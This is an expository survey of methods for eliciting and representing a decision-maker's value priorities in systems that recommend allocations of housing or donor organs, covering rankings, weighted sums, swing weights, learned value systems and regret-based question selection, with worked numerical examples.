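# Eliciting and representing a decision-maker's values for systems that recommend allocations

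## From a person's values to a recommended allocation

Decision-support systems are computer programs that help a person choose among options. Some recommend how to allocate scarce resources, such as donor organs, subsidised housing or public money. One way of allocating flats may keep the most people housed, while another may do more for the people in greatest need. To rank the two, a program needs some account of how much each aim matters, as well as the facts. Value elicitation means getting that account from a particular person and writing it in a form that a computer can use.

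The decision-maker is the person whose values the system should follow when it recommends an allocation. A value is a standard by which a person judges allocations. For scarce medical resources, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) lists the usual values as maximising benefit, treating people equally, giving priority to the worst off, and promoting "instrumental value", which means favouring people who can help others. Most people accept several of these but differ over their relative importance. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) calls that relative importance a person's value preferences. A set of values together with one person's ordering of them is a value system. Sufficiently precise priorities, combined with facts about the options, also yield a ranking of the options, and some writers call that ranking a value system too.

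The options are usually allocation policies, which are rules for deciding who receives a scarce resource. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) describes one in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people were homeless on any given night and 22,769 housing units became available over a year. People seeking help answer a questionnaire that yields a vulnerability score from 0 to 17. The policy recommends long-term housing with support services for those who score 12 or more, short-term rental assistance for those who score 7 or less, and either one for those in between. The policy is easy to understand, but nobody designed it to achieve a particular balance of effectiveness and fairness. Officials at the city's homeless services authority told the researchers they had repeatedly struggled to connect policies to their own value judgements.

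### Four steps

The first step is to list the values relevant to the decision, and the people concerned should help draw up this list. Liscio and colleagues consider general lists of human values too generic for practical use, because a value that is central in one setting may be irrelevant in another.

Someone must then score each option on each value. These scores form a grounding, which describes how far each option serves each value before anyone weights the values against each other. A grounding is based on attributes, which are measurable features of an option or of a person in need, such as life years gained or time spent waiting. Vayanos and colleagues measured the effectiveness of a housing policy by the expected number of people still housed after a year. For fairness they used, among other things, the average result for whichever racial, age or gender group fared worst. These choices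 are contestable, since values can be interpreted in different ways. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that fairness can mean a balance of give and take or an equal division of the workload. Two officials who care equally about fairness may therefore score the same policy differently, and asking a decision-maker about priorities will not correct a grounding that they would reject.

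Once the scores are in place, the system has to learn the decision-maker's priorities. Elicitation means learning a person's value preferences by asking questions or by interpreting their choices and explanations. It often produces a set of weights, numbers that represent how much a fixed improvement on one attribute counts relative to improvements on the others. The weights go into a utility function, a formula that gives higher scores to options the person prefers.

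The system can then recommend the option with the highest utility. Usually, though, a few answers are consistent with many different weights, and the best option depends on the weights. One way to choose is by regret, the utility the decision-maker loses by taking the recommended option instead of their true best one. A cautious approach is to recommend the option whose maximum regret, across all weights consistent with the answers, is smallest.

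### A housing example

Suppose a housing official must choose among three allocation policies and accepts three values: total benefit, equality and need. Analysts have scored each policy on each value from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the policy serves that value better. The numbers are invented for this example.

| Policy | Total benefit | Equality | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
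| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Policy A does best on total benefit and worst on equality and need. Policy B does worst on total benefit and best on equality and need, and Policy C lies between them on all three values. No policy matches or beats another on every value, so the table alone doesn't rule any out. The recommendation depends on the official's priorities.

### Evidence about a person's priorities

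The official could rank the three values in order of importance or rate each one, for example by giving it points out of 100. Both methods are quick, but the official has to judge the values in the abstract. Liscio and colleagues object that direct questionnaires often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers, which do not match what people do in real life. Context also affects how people rank values. In Liscio and colleagues' example, a person who generally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order during a pandemic.

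In a pairwise comparison, the official sees two options and says which is better, without having to state any weights. Some surveys also record how strong the preference is, but Vayanos and colleagues report that researchers often prefer the plain choice because it produces fewer response errors. Choosing C over A rules out every set of weights that would rank A above C, and further answers narrow the possibilities again. These surveys typically stop after about ten questions to avoid tiring people.

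Past behaviour is an attractive source of evidence about values because the choices were real. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn value systems from observed sequences of actions, though so far only in simulated settings. They acknowledge the well-known difficulty that many different sets of priorities can explain the same behaviour. Allocation adds another difficulty, because decisions also depend on what is available and when. Los Angeles housing staff often depart from the recommended policy because there are too few units, or because a newly free unit goes to someone already waiting rather than being held for a more vulnerable person. A record of who received housing therefore reflects shortage and timing as well as people's values.

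Written reasons can help clarify an ambiguous choice. An official who picks policy B might care about equality or about need, since B scores highest on both, and a sentence of explanation may show which. Liscio and colleagues propose that systems infer values from actions and justifications together. They add that people are often not fully aware of their own priorities, so a system should also help them reflect.

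Answers from any of these sources may show inconsistency, instability, or indecision. Inconsistency means that no single set of value preferences in the chosen model can explain a person's answers or reasons, as when an official prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Instability means that the person answers the same question differently at different times. Indecision means that the person has no settled answer to a comparison, either because they are indifferent or because their values conflict. These problems call for different remedies, and a system that treats them all as random error may misjudge what the person cares about.

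### Asking about cases and asking about outcomes

A person can be asked which of two patients should receive a kidney, or which of two sets of yearly results from the whole system is better. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that questions about individuals confuse means with ends, because choosing a patient is a means by which the allocation policy produces results. A person who answers such questions is in effect designing the policy without seeing what thousands of similar choices would add up to.

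One way to elicit values is to ask people to choose between outcome profiles, which list the system-wide results of an allocation policy, with one number per attribute. In a sample question about heart transplants, one profile has an average of 9.7 life years gained per donor, and 53.5 per cent of patients who remain on the waiting list survive a year. The other has 10.4 life years and 67.4 per cent survival, which means 692 fewer deaths a year, but the share of patients from disadvantaged communities who receive a transplant falls from 62.6 to 57.2 per cent. Both profiles also include two other transplant rates and the average distance a donor heart travels. The participant picks one profile or answers that the two are too close to call, and software can later search for a policy that produces the results people favour.

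The argument against questions about individuals is strong for designing a policy, since a preference for one patient over another doesn't define a quantity for the software to maximise. It is weaker as a general argument, because many people have firmer views about two patients than about a table of six percentages and averages. They may also object to how a policy treats someone, whatever its overall results, for instance because it uses race to decide. An outcome profile omits that objection unless someone adds an attribute for it. Vayanos and colleagues added one to their housing profiles, which show the results for each group and the number of protected characteristics, such as race or gender, that a policy uses. The wording of a question therefore matters less than whether the attributes shown include everything the decision-maker cares about.

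### Where the methods come from

Benjamin Franklin described a method of balancing pros and cons in a letter of 1772. The modern theory of weighing conflicting aims owes much to decision analysis, the study of how to make difficult choices systematically, and in particular to Keeney and Raiffa (1976). *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* sets out how a decision-maker can work through the trade-offs between conflicting objectives instead of reducing everything to a single objective such as money.

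Market researchers developed conjoint analysis, in which they describe a product as a bundle of attributes, ask people to choose between bundles, and infer from the choices how much people value each attribute. The same method can be applied to housing policies almost unchanged.

Researchers in artificial intelligence then concentrated on the burden of asking people about their preferences. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, start from the common observation that stating preferences is onerous. But a good decision rarely requires knowing all of them. Craig Boutilier points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that a person's view of an impossible outcome doesn't affect the choice, and that even relevant information may not be worth the effort of obtaining it. Much of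 the later work on preference elicitation concerns which question to ask next.

Value inference is the newest of these lines of research. Liscio and colleagues divide it into identifying the relevant values, estimating each person's value system and, when a group must decide, combining the results. Researchers using conjoint analysis can stop once they find that a respondent cares about waiting times, but those using value inference also try to identify the value behind that concern.

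### Why people cannot simply state their weights

Vayanos and colleagues found that officials can choose between two policies but have great difficulty articulating a full set of preferences. Most of this procedure would be unnecessary if the housing official could write down three accurate weights.

Eliciting values is hard partly because people overlook things they care about. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) asked business students to list the objectives that mattered in choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. The 62 who completed the task correctly listed 7.4 objectives on average. They then saw a list of 28 and ticked an average of 13.6 as relevant, of which 7.6 had been missing from their own lists. People may tick too many objectives when given a prepared list, but 71 per cent of the students had missed at least one objective that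 they later ranked among their top five. An official asked to weight three values may likewise be leaving out another that matters to them.

A weight also means something more exact than "importance". *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much a person must gain on one objective to make up for doing less well on another. This depends on the amounts at stake. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), gives the example of buying a family car. Safety is very important, but if all the cars on offer are about equally safe, it should have little weight in choosing among them. In the two experiments of *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), participants who were asked directly about importance did not adjust their weights to the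 range of outcomes on offer. Methods that made people consider the range led them to adjust their weights, but by less than the theory requires.

The most basic problem with eliciting weights is that they may not exist before anyone asks. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews an experiment about two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67 per cent took the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. The two procedures should have revealed the same priorities but gave nearly opposite ones. Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences as they answer, especially when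 the options are complex and unfamiliar.

Allocation policies fit that description well. Vayanos and colleagues, like most designers of elicitation methods, assume that every user has a true set of weights, unknown even to the user, which the questions gradually uncover. If Slovic is right, the questions partly create the weights they are meant to measure. The result can still be useful, since a person can work out a considered view under questioning and then stand by it. But the design of the questions then affects the decision, and a close fit between weights and answers is weak evidence that the weights express a settled view.

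### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Formal theory shows what follows from a set of assumptions, for example how many questions are enough to find a person's weights if the person always answers in accordance with them. A proof can't show whether anyone actually answers that way. Simulation has a similar limit, because an artificial respondent makes only the kinds of mistake that its programmer included. Its great advantage is that the researchers invent the decision-maker, so they know the true weights and can measure exactly how far a recommendation falls short, which they can't do with a real person.

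Experiments that ask people the same question more than once measure how stable their answers are. When two answers differ, the experiment alone does not show which is closer to the person's considered view, or whether the person was careless, was torn, or had learned something in between. Interviews are better at bringing out such reasons, along with considerations the researchers had not thought to include. However, they usually involve few people, and what people say about their reasoning may not match how they choose. Surveys that collect both choices and written reasons let researchers check that match directly and with more people, but respondents seldom have to live with the consequences of a choice and may write the reason only after making it.

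User trials test whether people can complete an elicitation procedure and whether the resulting weights predict their answers to new questions. Accurate predictions don't establish that those people would accept the recommendation in a real decision. Researchers can also test how well a language model asks questions, interprets explanations or predicts choices, and how its judgements compare with human ones. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), for instance, examines whether models show the same disagreement and indecision as people when allocating medical resources. Such results may not hold for other models or prompts, and a model's fluent account of someone's values is no evidence that the person holds them. Case reports from organisations that allocate organs or food record what happened under real legal, financial and political constraints. They rarely compare this with what would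 have happened under another method, so they can show that an approach was workable in one place but not that it produced better decisions.

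## Formal theory: rankings, weights and value systems

The more a decision-maker tells a system about their priorities, the more it can recommend, but each addition requires an assumption about how the person thinks. Four ways of representing priorities are common. A partial order ranks some pairs of values and leaves others unranked. A total ranking orders all the values. Strict priority adds a rule that no gain on a lower value can make up for a loss on a higher one. A weighted sum replaces that rule with rates of exchange between the values.

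### Partial orders

An official may be sure that total benefit matters at least as much as need but not know where equality ranks. A partial order can record this because it doesn't have to rank every pair of values. It must still be consistent, so if benefit outranks need and need outranks equality, then benefit must outrank equality. The other three representations have to rank every pair, so they can't record a conflict that the person hasn't resolved.

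A system can make some recommendations without knowing the official's priorities. Suppose analysts add a policy D to the housing example, with scores of 0.70 for total benefit, 0.55 for equality and 0.50 for need. The system can drop D because C does better on the first two values and equally well on the third. The official's one statement also rules out a policy E with scores of 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55. E beats C by 0.05 on need but trails it by 0.10 on total benefit, so C is better for anyone who counts a point of benefit at least as heavily as a point of need. Neither test rules out A, B or C. A partial order usually produces a shortlist like this one, and the official still has to choose from it.

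### Total rankings

Suppose the official now ranks total benefit first, equality second and need third. If the weights add up to 1, the ranking requires only that total benefit get at least as much weight as equality, and equality at least as much as need. Many sets of weights meet that requirement, and the best policy depends on which set is used.

| Weights (benefit, equality, need) | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Best |
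|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.66 | A |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 | C |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | B |

Each policy in the example is best under some set of weights that respects this ranking. All the weights that respect it form a triangle. At one corner, only total benefit counts, and policy A is best. At another, total benefit and equality count equally, need has no weight, and C is best. At the third, all three values count equally, and B is best. Policy A is best in about 53 per cent of the triangle, C in 39 per cent and B in 8 per cent.

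A system that must produce a recommendation from a ranking alone can pick one point in the triangle to stand for all the others. Rank-order centroid weights are the best-known choice. For *m* values, the value in place *i* receives the weight

(1/*m*) × (1/*i* + 1/(*i* + 1) + … + 1/*m*).

With three values, the first weight is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.61. The second is (1/2 + 1/3)/3, about 0.28, and the third is (1/3)/3, about 0.11. With these weights, A scores 0.68, C 0.66 and B 0.59, so the system recommends A.

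The formula is the average of the triangle's corners. The economist Bonifacio Llamazares calls this average the centroid, or centre of gravity, of a simplex, which is the equivalent of a triangle in any number of dimensions. Because a policy's score changes in proportion to the weights, its score at the centroid equals its average score over the whole triangle. The policy that scores highest under the formula therefore has the highest expected score if every set of weights within the ranking is equally likely. The cautious rule of minimising maximum regret also happens to favour A here, because the most the official could lose by choosing A is 0.10, compared with 0.18 for C and 0.40 for B.

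The assumption of equal likelihood is open to doubt. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* evaluated three formulas for turning ranks into weights and found them all surprisingly good at identifying the best option, with the centroid formula the most accurate. But any test that draws the true weights evenly from the triangle favours the centroid by construction. Burk and Nehring (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, compared eight formulas with a large sample of weights people had given in real analyses. On average, the sum reciprocal formula came closest. For three attributes, it adds the reciprocal of each rank (1, 1/2, 1/3) to an evenly falling score (1, 2/3, 1/3), then rescales the totals to sum to 1.

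In the housing example, the sum reciprocal weights are about 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17, which give C a score of 0.645 and A a score of 0.630. Two respectable formulas thus produce different recommendations from the same ranking. An official whose decision depends on which formula is used would do better to answer one more question about whether A or C is preferable. How to choose such questions is a separate research topic.

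### Strict priority

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic order, the system compares options on the most important value and uses the next one only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then their second. The official must rank the values and accept this rule. The method then requires only data on which option is better on each value, not how much better it is.

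When total benefit is ranked first, it recommends A. It would still recommend A if A led C by only 0.001 on total benefit and scored zero on equality. Finely measured outcomes rarely tie, so in practice the values ranked below the first have almost no effect. Few people who say that one value matters most mean to give the others so little influence.

Strict priority is more plausible when it applies to categories of patient. The current American policy for adult hearts, which Zilberstein and colleagues set out in full, ranks patients in 68 tiers based on medical status, blood match and distance, and then by waiting time within each tier. Patients of status 1, the highest, come first if they are within 500 nautical miles, but those between 500 and 1,000 miles away come after status 3 patients within 250 miles. The policy's designers had therefore already traded urgency against distance when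 they ordered the tiers. The drawback is that a small difference in distance can change a patient's priority abruptly. A status 1 patient with the best blood match is in tier 1 at 499 miles and in tier 7 at 501.

An example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows how strict priority differs from weighting. A driver who considers efficiency twice as important as sustainability must choose between a city route and a motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency, which measures time lost, and −2.0 for sustainability, which measures fuel burned. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has strict priority, the driver takes the city route. If efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway, because a large saving in fuel makes up for a small loss of time.

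### Weighted sums and the independence condition

A weighted sum multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. To use one, the official must say how much of one value makes up for a given loss of another. If total benefit has a weight of 0.6 and equality 0.3, for instance, a gain of 0.2 in equality exactly offsets a loss of 0.1 in total benefit. Specifying these trade-offs is demanding, but it lets the system rank any set of policies, including ones nobody has designed yet, and measure how far apart they are.

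Adding up scores makes sense only under a condition that Keeney and Raiffa call mutual preferential independence. Whenever two options have the same levels on some attributes, the person's preference between them must not depend on what those levels are. If there are three or more attributes, and this condition and some technical requirements hold, a sum of separate scores for each attribute can represent the person's preferences.

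Concern for equality can easily break the condition. Suppose the attributes are the percentages of people housed in three districts, and an official is judging a change that lowers the first district from 50 to 45 and raises the second from 50 to 80. If the third district is at 50, the official may reject the change because it makes an equal outcome unequal. If the third is at 80, the same official may accept the change because it leaves one district behind instead of two. Adding up separate scores for the districts cannot reproduce both answers, because the same change in the first two districts would have to be a net loss in one case and a net gain in the other.

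The official's judgement is coherent, and a different choice of attributes can represent it. Suppose the attributes are the average of the three district figures and the gap between the best and worst districts, and the score is the average minus half the gap. The change then lowers the score from 50 to about 41 when the third district is at 50, and raises it from 45 to about 51 when the third district is at 80. Independence therefore depends on the attributes as much as on the person, and analysts who find it violated should first ask whether they have left out something the person cares about. Adding attributes works less well for priorities that concern a whole rule.

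Even when independence holds, an attribute's score may not rise in proportion to its amount. The simple weighted sum used in most of this work also assumes that every extra unit of an attribute counts the same. It therefore cannot represent an official who insists on a minimum level of equality but cares little about improvements above it, or diminishing returns, as when housing the first thousand people matters more than housing the tenth thousand.

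### Ranges and swing weights

A weight has no meaning until someone specifies the range of its attribute, yet Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts unfamiliar with the mathematics assess weights by importance alone. In the driver's example, halving the time unit doubles the efficiency scores to −3.6 and −4.2. If the weights stay at 2 and 1, the totals become −9.2 for the city route and −9.6 for the motorway. The driver switches to the city route, though nothing about the roads or the driver has changed.

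The same problem affects the interpretation of published weights. In the heart transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues, participants gave average weights of 0.37 to life years gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. Each attribute is scaled from 0 to 1, which covers 5 to 22 years for life years and 50 to 100 per cent for survival. One extra life year therefore counts for about as much as four percentage points of survival. If the life-years scale had stopped at 13.5 years, the same preferences would have produced weights of about 0.23 for life years and 0.34 for survival, and a reader would have concluded that survival mattered more.

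Waiting-list survival varied only from 87.3 to 87.6 per cent across the four allocation policies that the researchers simulated, so the second-largest weight in the formula had almost no effect on the differences between the policies' scores. Most of those differences came from life years, which varied from about 4.5 to 10.2.

In swing weighting, the questions account for each attribute's range. The official imagines a policy with the worst available result on every attribute and chooses the attribute they would most like to raise to its best available level. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points. The official then rates the other swings against it, and the analyst divides each rating by the total to get the weights.

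One official in the table gives weights of 0.40 to total benefit, 0.35 to equality and 0.25 to need. Among the three policies, total benefit ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, so its swing is worth 0.40 × 0.4, or 0.16. Equality ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, so its swing is worth 0.175, and need ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, so its swing is worth 0.05. This official should therefore give 100 points to equality, about 91 to total benefit and about 29 to need. Total benefit has the largest weight when the scales run from 0 to 1, but equality has the largest weight when they cover only the range of the three policies. Policy B scores highest under both sets of weights, provided that each set is used with its own scale.

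The question "which value matters most to you?" therefore has no single correct answer, and a bare ranking of values is even less informative than the triangle suggested. Swing weights also depend on the range of each attribute, so if analysts add a policy that extends a range, they must ask again or recalculate. Parnell and Trainor developed a swing weight matrix, a table that places each attribute by its importance and its variation, so that analysts have to consider the two together. Other ways of obtaining weights, such as the analytic hierarchy process favoured in organ allocation, also need clearly stated ranges. Even when the ranges are stated, people tend to adjust their weights too little for them.

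### Shared meanings and personal value systems

Analysts supplied the scores in the housing example. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) propose learning such scores from people too. Their framework has two layers. The first is a grounding, shared by the whole society, that ranks the options separately on each value. The second is each person's value system, an overall ranking derived from those separate ones. Two officials can then agree that policy B is more equal than policy A and still disagree about which is better.

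Both layers allow ties but require every pair of options to be comparable, although the researchers acknowledge that conflicting values can leave human preferences incomplete. They also accept that a shared grounding may not exist in some societies, such as multicultural ones.

To make the orderings computable, they give each option a numerical score on each value and represent a value system as a weighted sum of those scores. The data come from asking people which of two options better serves a particular value and which they prefer overall. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula, links the scores to the answers. It gives an option with score *a* a probability of exp(*a*)/(exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) of being chosen over one with score *b*. Equal scores therefore give a probability of one half, and a wider gap makes the answer more certain. The algorithm adjusts the weights and the neural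 network that produces the scores until the formula fits the answers.

The algorithm sorts people into groups instead of fitting separate weights for each person. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best match their choices, refits each group's weights, and repeats. Pooling people this way helps when each has answered only a few questions, but each person then gets the group's weights, not their own. The researchers judge the result by three measures. Coherence is the share of single-value comparisons that the grounding reproduces. Representativeness is the share of overall choices that people's group weights reproduce. Conciseness is the rate at which the two most similar groups disagree, and a low rate suggests the groups are redundant. The algorithm puts coherence first and then balances the other two.

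Settling the grounding first and fitting the weights afterwards can make a person look irrational, as an example in the 2025 paper shows. Option 1 scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, option 2 scores 0 and 1, and option 3 scores 0.3 and 0.7. A person prefers option 1 to option 2, and option 2 to option 3. The first preference requires the first value to have the larger weight, and the second requires the opposite, so no weights fit. If option 3 instead scores 0.3 on both values, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit both preferences. The order of the options on each value is the same in both groundings, so answers about which option serves a value better can't distinguish between them.

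Asking how much better an option is removes this ambiguity. In their framework for individuals, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if people report the strength of each comparison exactly, and a chain of comparisons connects all the options, the learned scores for a value can differ from the true ones only by a constant. The Bradley–Terry formula depends on the difference between two scores, so each reported strength fixes one difference, and the chain fixes the rest. The constant doesn't affect any weighted comparison because it is added to every option's score on that value. People don't report strengths exactly, so the researchers suggest ratings on a numerical scale as an approximation.

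### Tests on travellers and simulated agents

The main test on human choices used a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single set of weights for everyone reproduced 80.7 per cent of the choices, and dividing people into three groups, each with its own weights, raised this to 84.5 per cent. About 262 people went into a group that put almost all its weight on comfort, 88 into one that mainly valued time, and 38 into one that mainly valued cost. Business travellers were heavily over-represented in the time group, and people on shopping trips in the cost group. The algorithm had no information about the purpose of the trips, so this is decent evidence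 that the groups reflect real differences between travellers.

The names of the values deserve less trust. The researchers did not ask the travellers about values but generated the answers from the journeys' attributes, counting a journey as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28 per cent of cases where neither journey had both advantages, nothing constrained the network's comfort scores. The single set of weights put 99 per cent on comfort, and the researchers suspect that the network had fitted the choices by adjusting these unconstrained scores. When they fixed the grounding first, the share of choices reproduced fell to 75 per cent. Learning the two layers together improved the fit, but partly by letting the "comfort" score include other influences on the travellers' choices.

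A network that wasn't constrained to respect the three values reproduced 96.4 per cent of the choices, but its scores matched the definitions of time, cost and comfort only about half the time or less. The researchers conclude that the travellers' preferences are more complex than linear weights on simple values can express. Some of the network's advantage in accuracy over a weighted sum may come from its greater flexibility to fit noise.

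The remaining tests used simulated agents, whose true weights are known. In a firefighting simulation with two values, professionalism and saving lives at any cost, the version for individuals recovered the weights almost exactly. In a route-choice simulation on part of Shanghai's road network, one agent had weights of 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency. The algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, but these weights still led to the same routes. Fast roads in the simulation also saved fuel, so the agent's choices did not reveal whether it was weighting efficiency or sustainability. This error is harmless as long as faster routes also save fuel. If the options change so that they no longer do, a system with the wrong weights will start to give bad advice.

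Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the group method to sequences of decisions. They tested it on 15 simulated firefighters and on 28 simulated drivers who balanced reaching a destination against safety and comfort. The extended method reproduced 96.8 per cent of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8 per cent of the drivers' on comparisons held back from training. An existing method reproduced 92.2 and 89.0 per cent. The extended method usually found four groups of firefighters where there were five. The researchers gave every agent a linear value system, so the results show that the algorithm can recover linear weights when they exist, but are no evidence that people have them. The researchers list non-linear and context-dependent value systems as future work.

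### The cost of assuming less

If linear weights are doubtful, a system might assume only that a person's utility function is monotone, meaning that improving one attribute without harming another never lowers their utility. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that this assumption alone is too weak to guarantee efficient elicitation.

Their result concerns two people with monotone utilities who must find an outcome profile with the highest combined utility. Each person's utility is 1 for profiles they approve of and 0 for profiles they reject. Each profile has *d* attributes, where *d* is even, and the squares of the attribute values add up to 1. Any procedure that finds an exact best profile with probability at least two thirds for every pair of such utilities needs an amount of communication that grows exponentially with *d* in the worst case.

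The proof considers profiles in which half the attributes share the same positive level and the others are zero. With 6 attributes there are 20 such profiles, and with 20 attributes there are 184,756. None of these profiles is at least as good as another on every attribute, because raising one attribute means lowering another. Monotonicity therefore never requires someone who approves of one of these profiles to approve of another, so each person may approve of any set of them.

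Alice and Bob each get one of the lists. If some profile is on both lists, the best combined utility is 2, and otherwise it is at most 1. Finding the best profile would therefore reveal whether the lists overlap. This is the set disjointness problem, and computer scientists have proved that solving it reliably takes communication proportional to the number of possible items, which here grows exponentially with *d*. Each answer to a pairwise comparison carries less than two bits, even with "too close to call" as an option, so the number of questions must also grow exponentially.

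Linear utilities take far fewer questions to learn than utilities assumed only to be monotone. Zilberstein and colleagues show that the minimum number of questions for linear utilities grows roughly as *d* log(1/*ε*), where *ε* is the permitted error, and they take the contrast as a reason to focus on linear models. Their argument establishes that an elicitation method must assume some structure beyond monotonicity, but it gives much weaker support to linearity in particular, because a sum of curved scores, with each curve described by a few numbers, also avoids the exponential growth. Strict priority takes even fewer questions, since ten yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of the 720 possible orders of six attributes. Choosing a model only by the number of questions would therefore favour strict priority, a rule that hardly anyone accepts.

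The bound also fits the case of a single decision-maker imperfectly. An official who approved of only one profile could identify it in *d* bits by saying whether each attribute belongs to the favoured half. If the official may only compare profiles of the permitted kind, the search could take more than 92,000 questions with 20 attributes, because every question that omits the favourite gets the answer "equal". But such an official would have to approve of one combination of ten attributes and be indifferent among all the rest, including those that differ from it by a single substitution. With the six attributes of the heart study, the construction yields only 20 profiles, which a person could read through.

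Whether linear weights describe people well enough has to be tested. In the heart study, each of 26 participants answered ten more questions after the system had learned their weights, and the weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers. The wrong predictions could come from curved or interacting preferences, or from people who would have answered differently on another day. Language models predicted the answers no better than the linear formula did. The researchers did not compare the formula with a sum of curved scores, which is the most natural alternative.

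## Simulation studies: choosing which questions to ask

If a weighted sum describes someone's preferences, each comparison they answer rules out some of the possible weights. The housing official ranked total benefit above equality and equality above need, which leaves a triangle of weights with corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Suppose the official now says that policy B is better than policy A. B scores 0.4 less than A on total benefit, 0.5 more on equality and 0.2 more on need, so the weights must satisfy

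−0.4*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂ + 0.2*w*₃ ≥ 0.

The weights that make the left-hand side zero lie on a straight line across the triangle. The answer removes all the weights on A's side of that line, about 71 per cent of the triangle, and each further answer makes another straight cut. An answer of "too close to call" leaves only the line, or a narrow band around it if the system allows for imprecision.

People will answer only so many questions, so it matters which ones they are asked. Some researchers want to shrink the set of possible weights quickly, while others care only about whether the final recommendation is good. They usually compare methods on simulated people, whose true weights they know. In the formulas below, *w*·*x* is the score of policy *x* under weights *w*, and *W* is the set of weights consistent with the answers so far.

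### Cutting planes

A cutting-plane method tries to make *W* small whatever the person answers. Formally,

*W* is the set of weight vectors *w* that have no negative weights, add up to 1, and satisfy *w*·(*x* − *y*) ≥ 0 for every answer "*x* is better than *y*".

A cut near the edge of *W* will probably remove very little, so the method looks for one through the middle. Zilberstein and colleagues define the middle as the analytic centre, the point in *W* that maximises

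Σ log *w*ᵢ + Σ log [*w*·(*x* − *y*)],

where the first sum runs over the attributes and the second over the answers so far. Each logarithm falls towards minus infinity as *w* approaches an edge, so the maximum lies away from all the edges. The program then constructs two hypothetical outcome profiles that score equally at the centre. They differ in the direction in which the sum of logarithms is flattest, which is roughly where the weights are still most uncertain.

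Once all the weights in *W* are within distance *ε* of one another, any of them is within *ε* of the true weights. But the number of questions this will take can't be known beforehand, and the method can stall when high accuracy is required.

### Minimax regret

Regret-based methods ask how much the person could lose by following the current recommendation. *RIGA* (2023) defines the criterion in three steps. The pairwise maximum regret of recommending *x* when *y* is available is the largest possible loss,

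PMR(*x*, *y*) = max over *w* in *W* of (*w*·*y* − *w*·*x*).

The maximum regret of *x* is its loss against the worst rival,

MR(*x*) = max over *y* of PMR(*x*, *y*),

and the system recommends the policy that achieves

MMR = min over *x* of MR(*x*).

Because scores change in proportion to the weights, the worst case always occurs at a corner of *W*. For the housing official, it is enough to check the three corners of the triangle.

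| Policy | Score at (1, 0, 0) | Score at (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Score at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | Lowest score | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.650 | 0.633 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| C | 0.720 | 0.660 | 0.607 | 0.607 | 0.180 |

Policy A has the smallest maximum regret. Its regret is largest at equal weights, where B beats it by 0.10. C's regret is largest when only total benefit counts, where it trails A by 0.18.

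If the official then says that B is better than A, the cut removes the corner (1, 0, 0) and creates two new corners, at about (0.56, 0.44, 0) and (0.47, 0.27, 0.27). This rules out the weights at which C lost most. C is now the best policy at every corner except equal weights, where it trails B by 0.027. Its maximum regret is therefore 0.027, compared with 0.033 for B and 0.10 for A, and the recommendation switches to C, even though the official was not asked about C.

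The same calculation can guide the choice of question. *UCP-Networks* (2013) proposes asking whichever question would reduce minimax regret most, considering one question at a time. The system stops when regret falls below a chosen threshold, or when no question would reduce regret enough to be worth asking. With a threshold of zero, it continues until it has found the person's best option.

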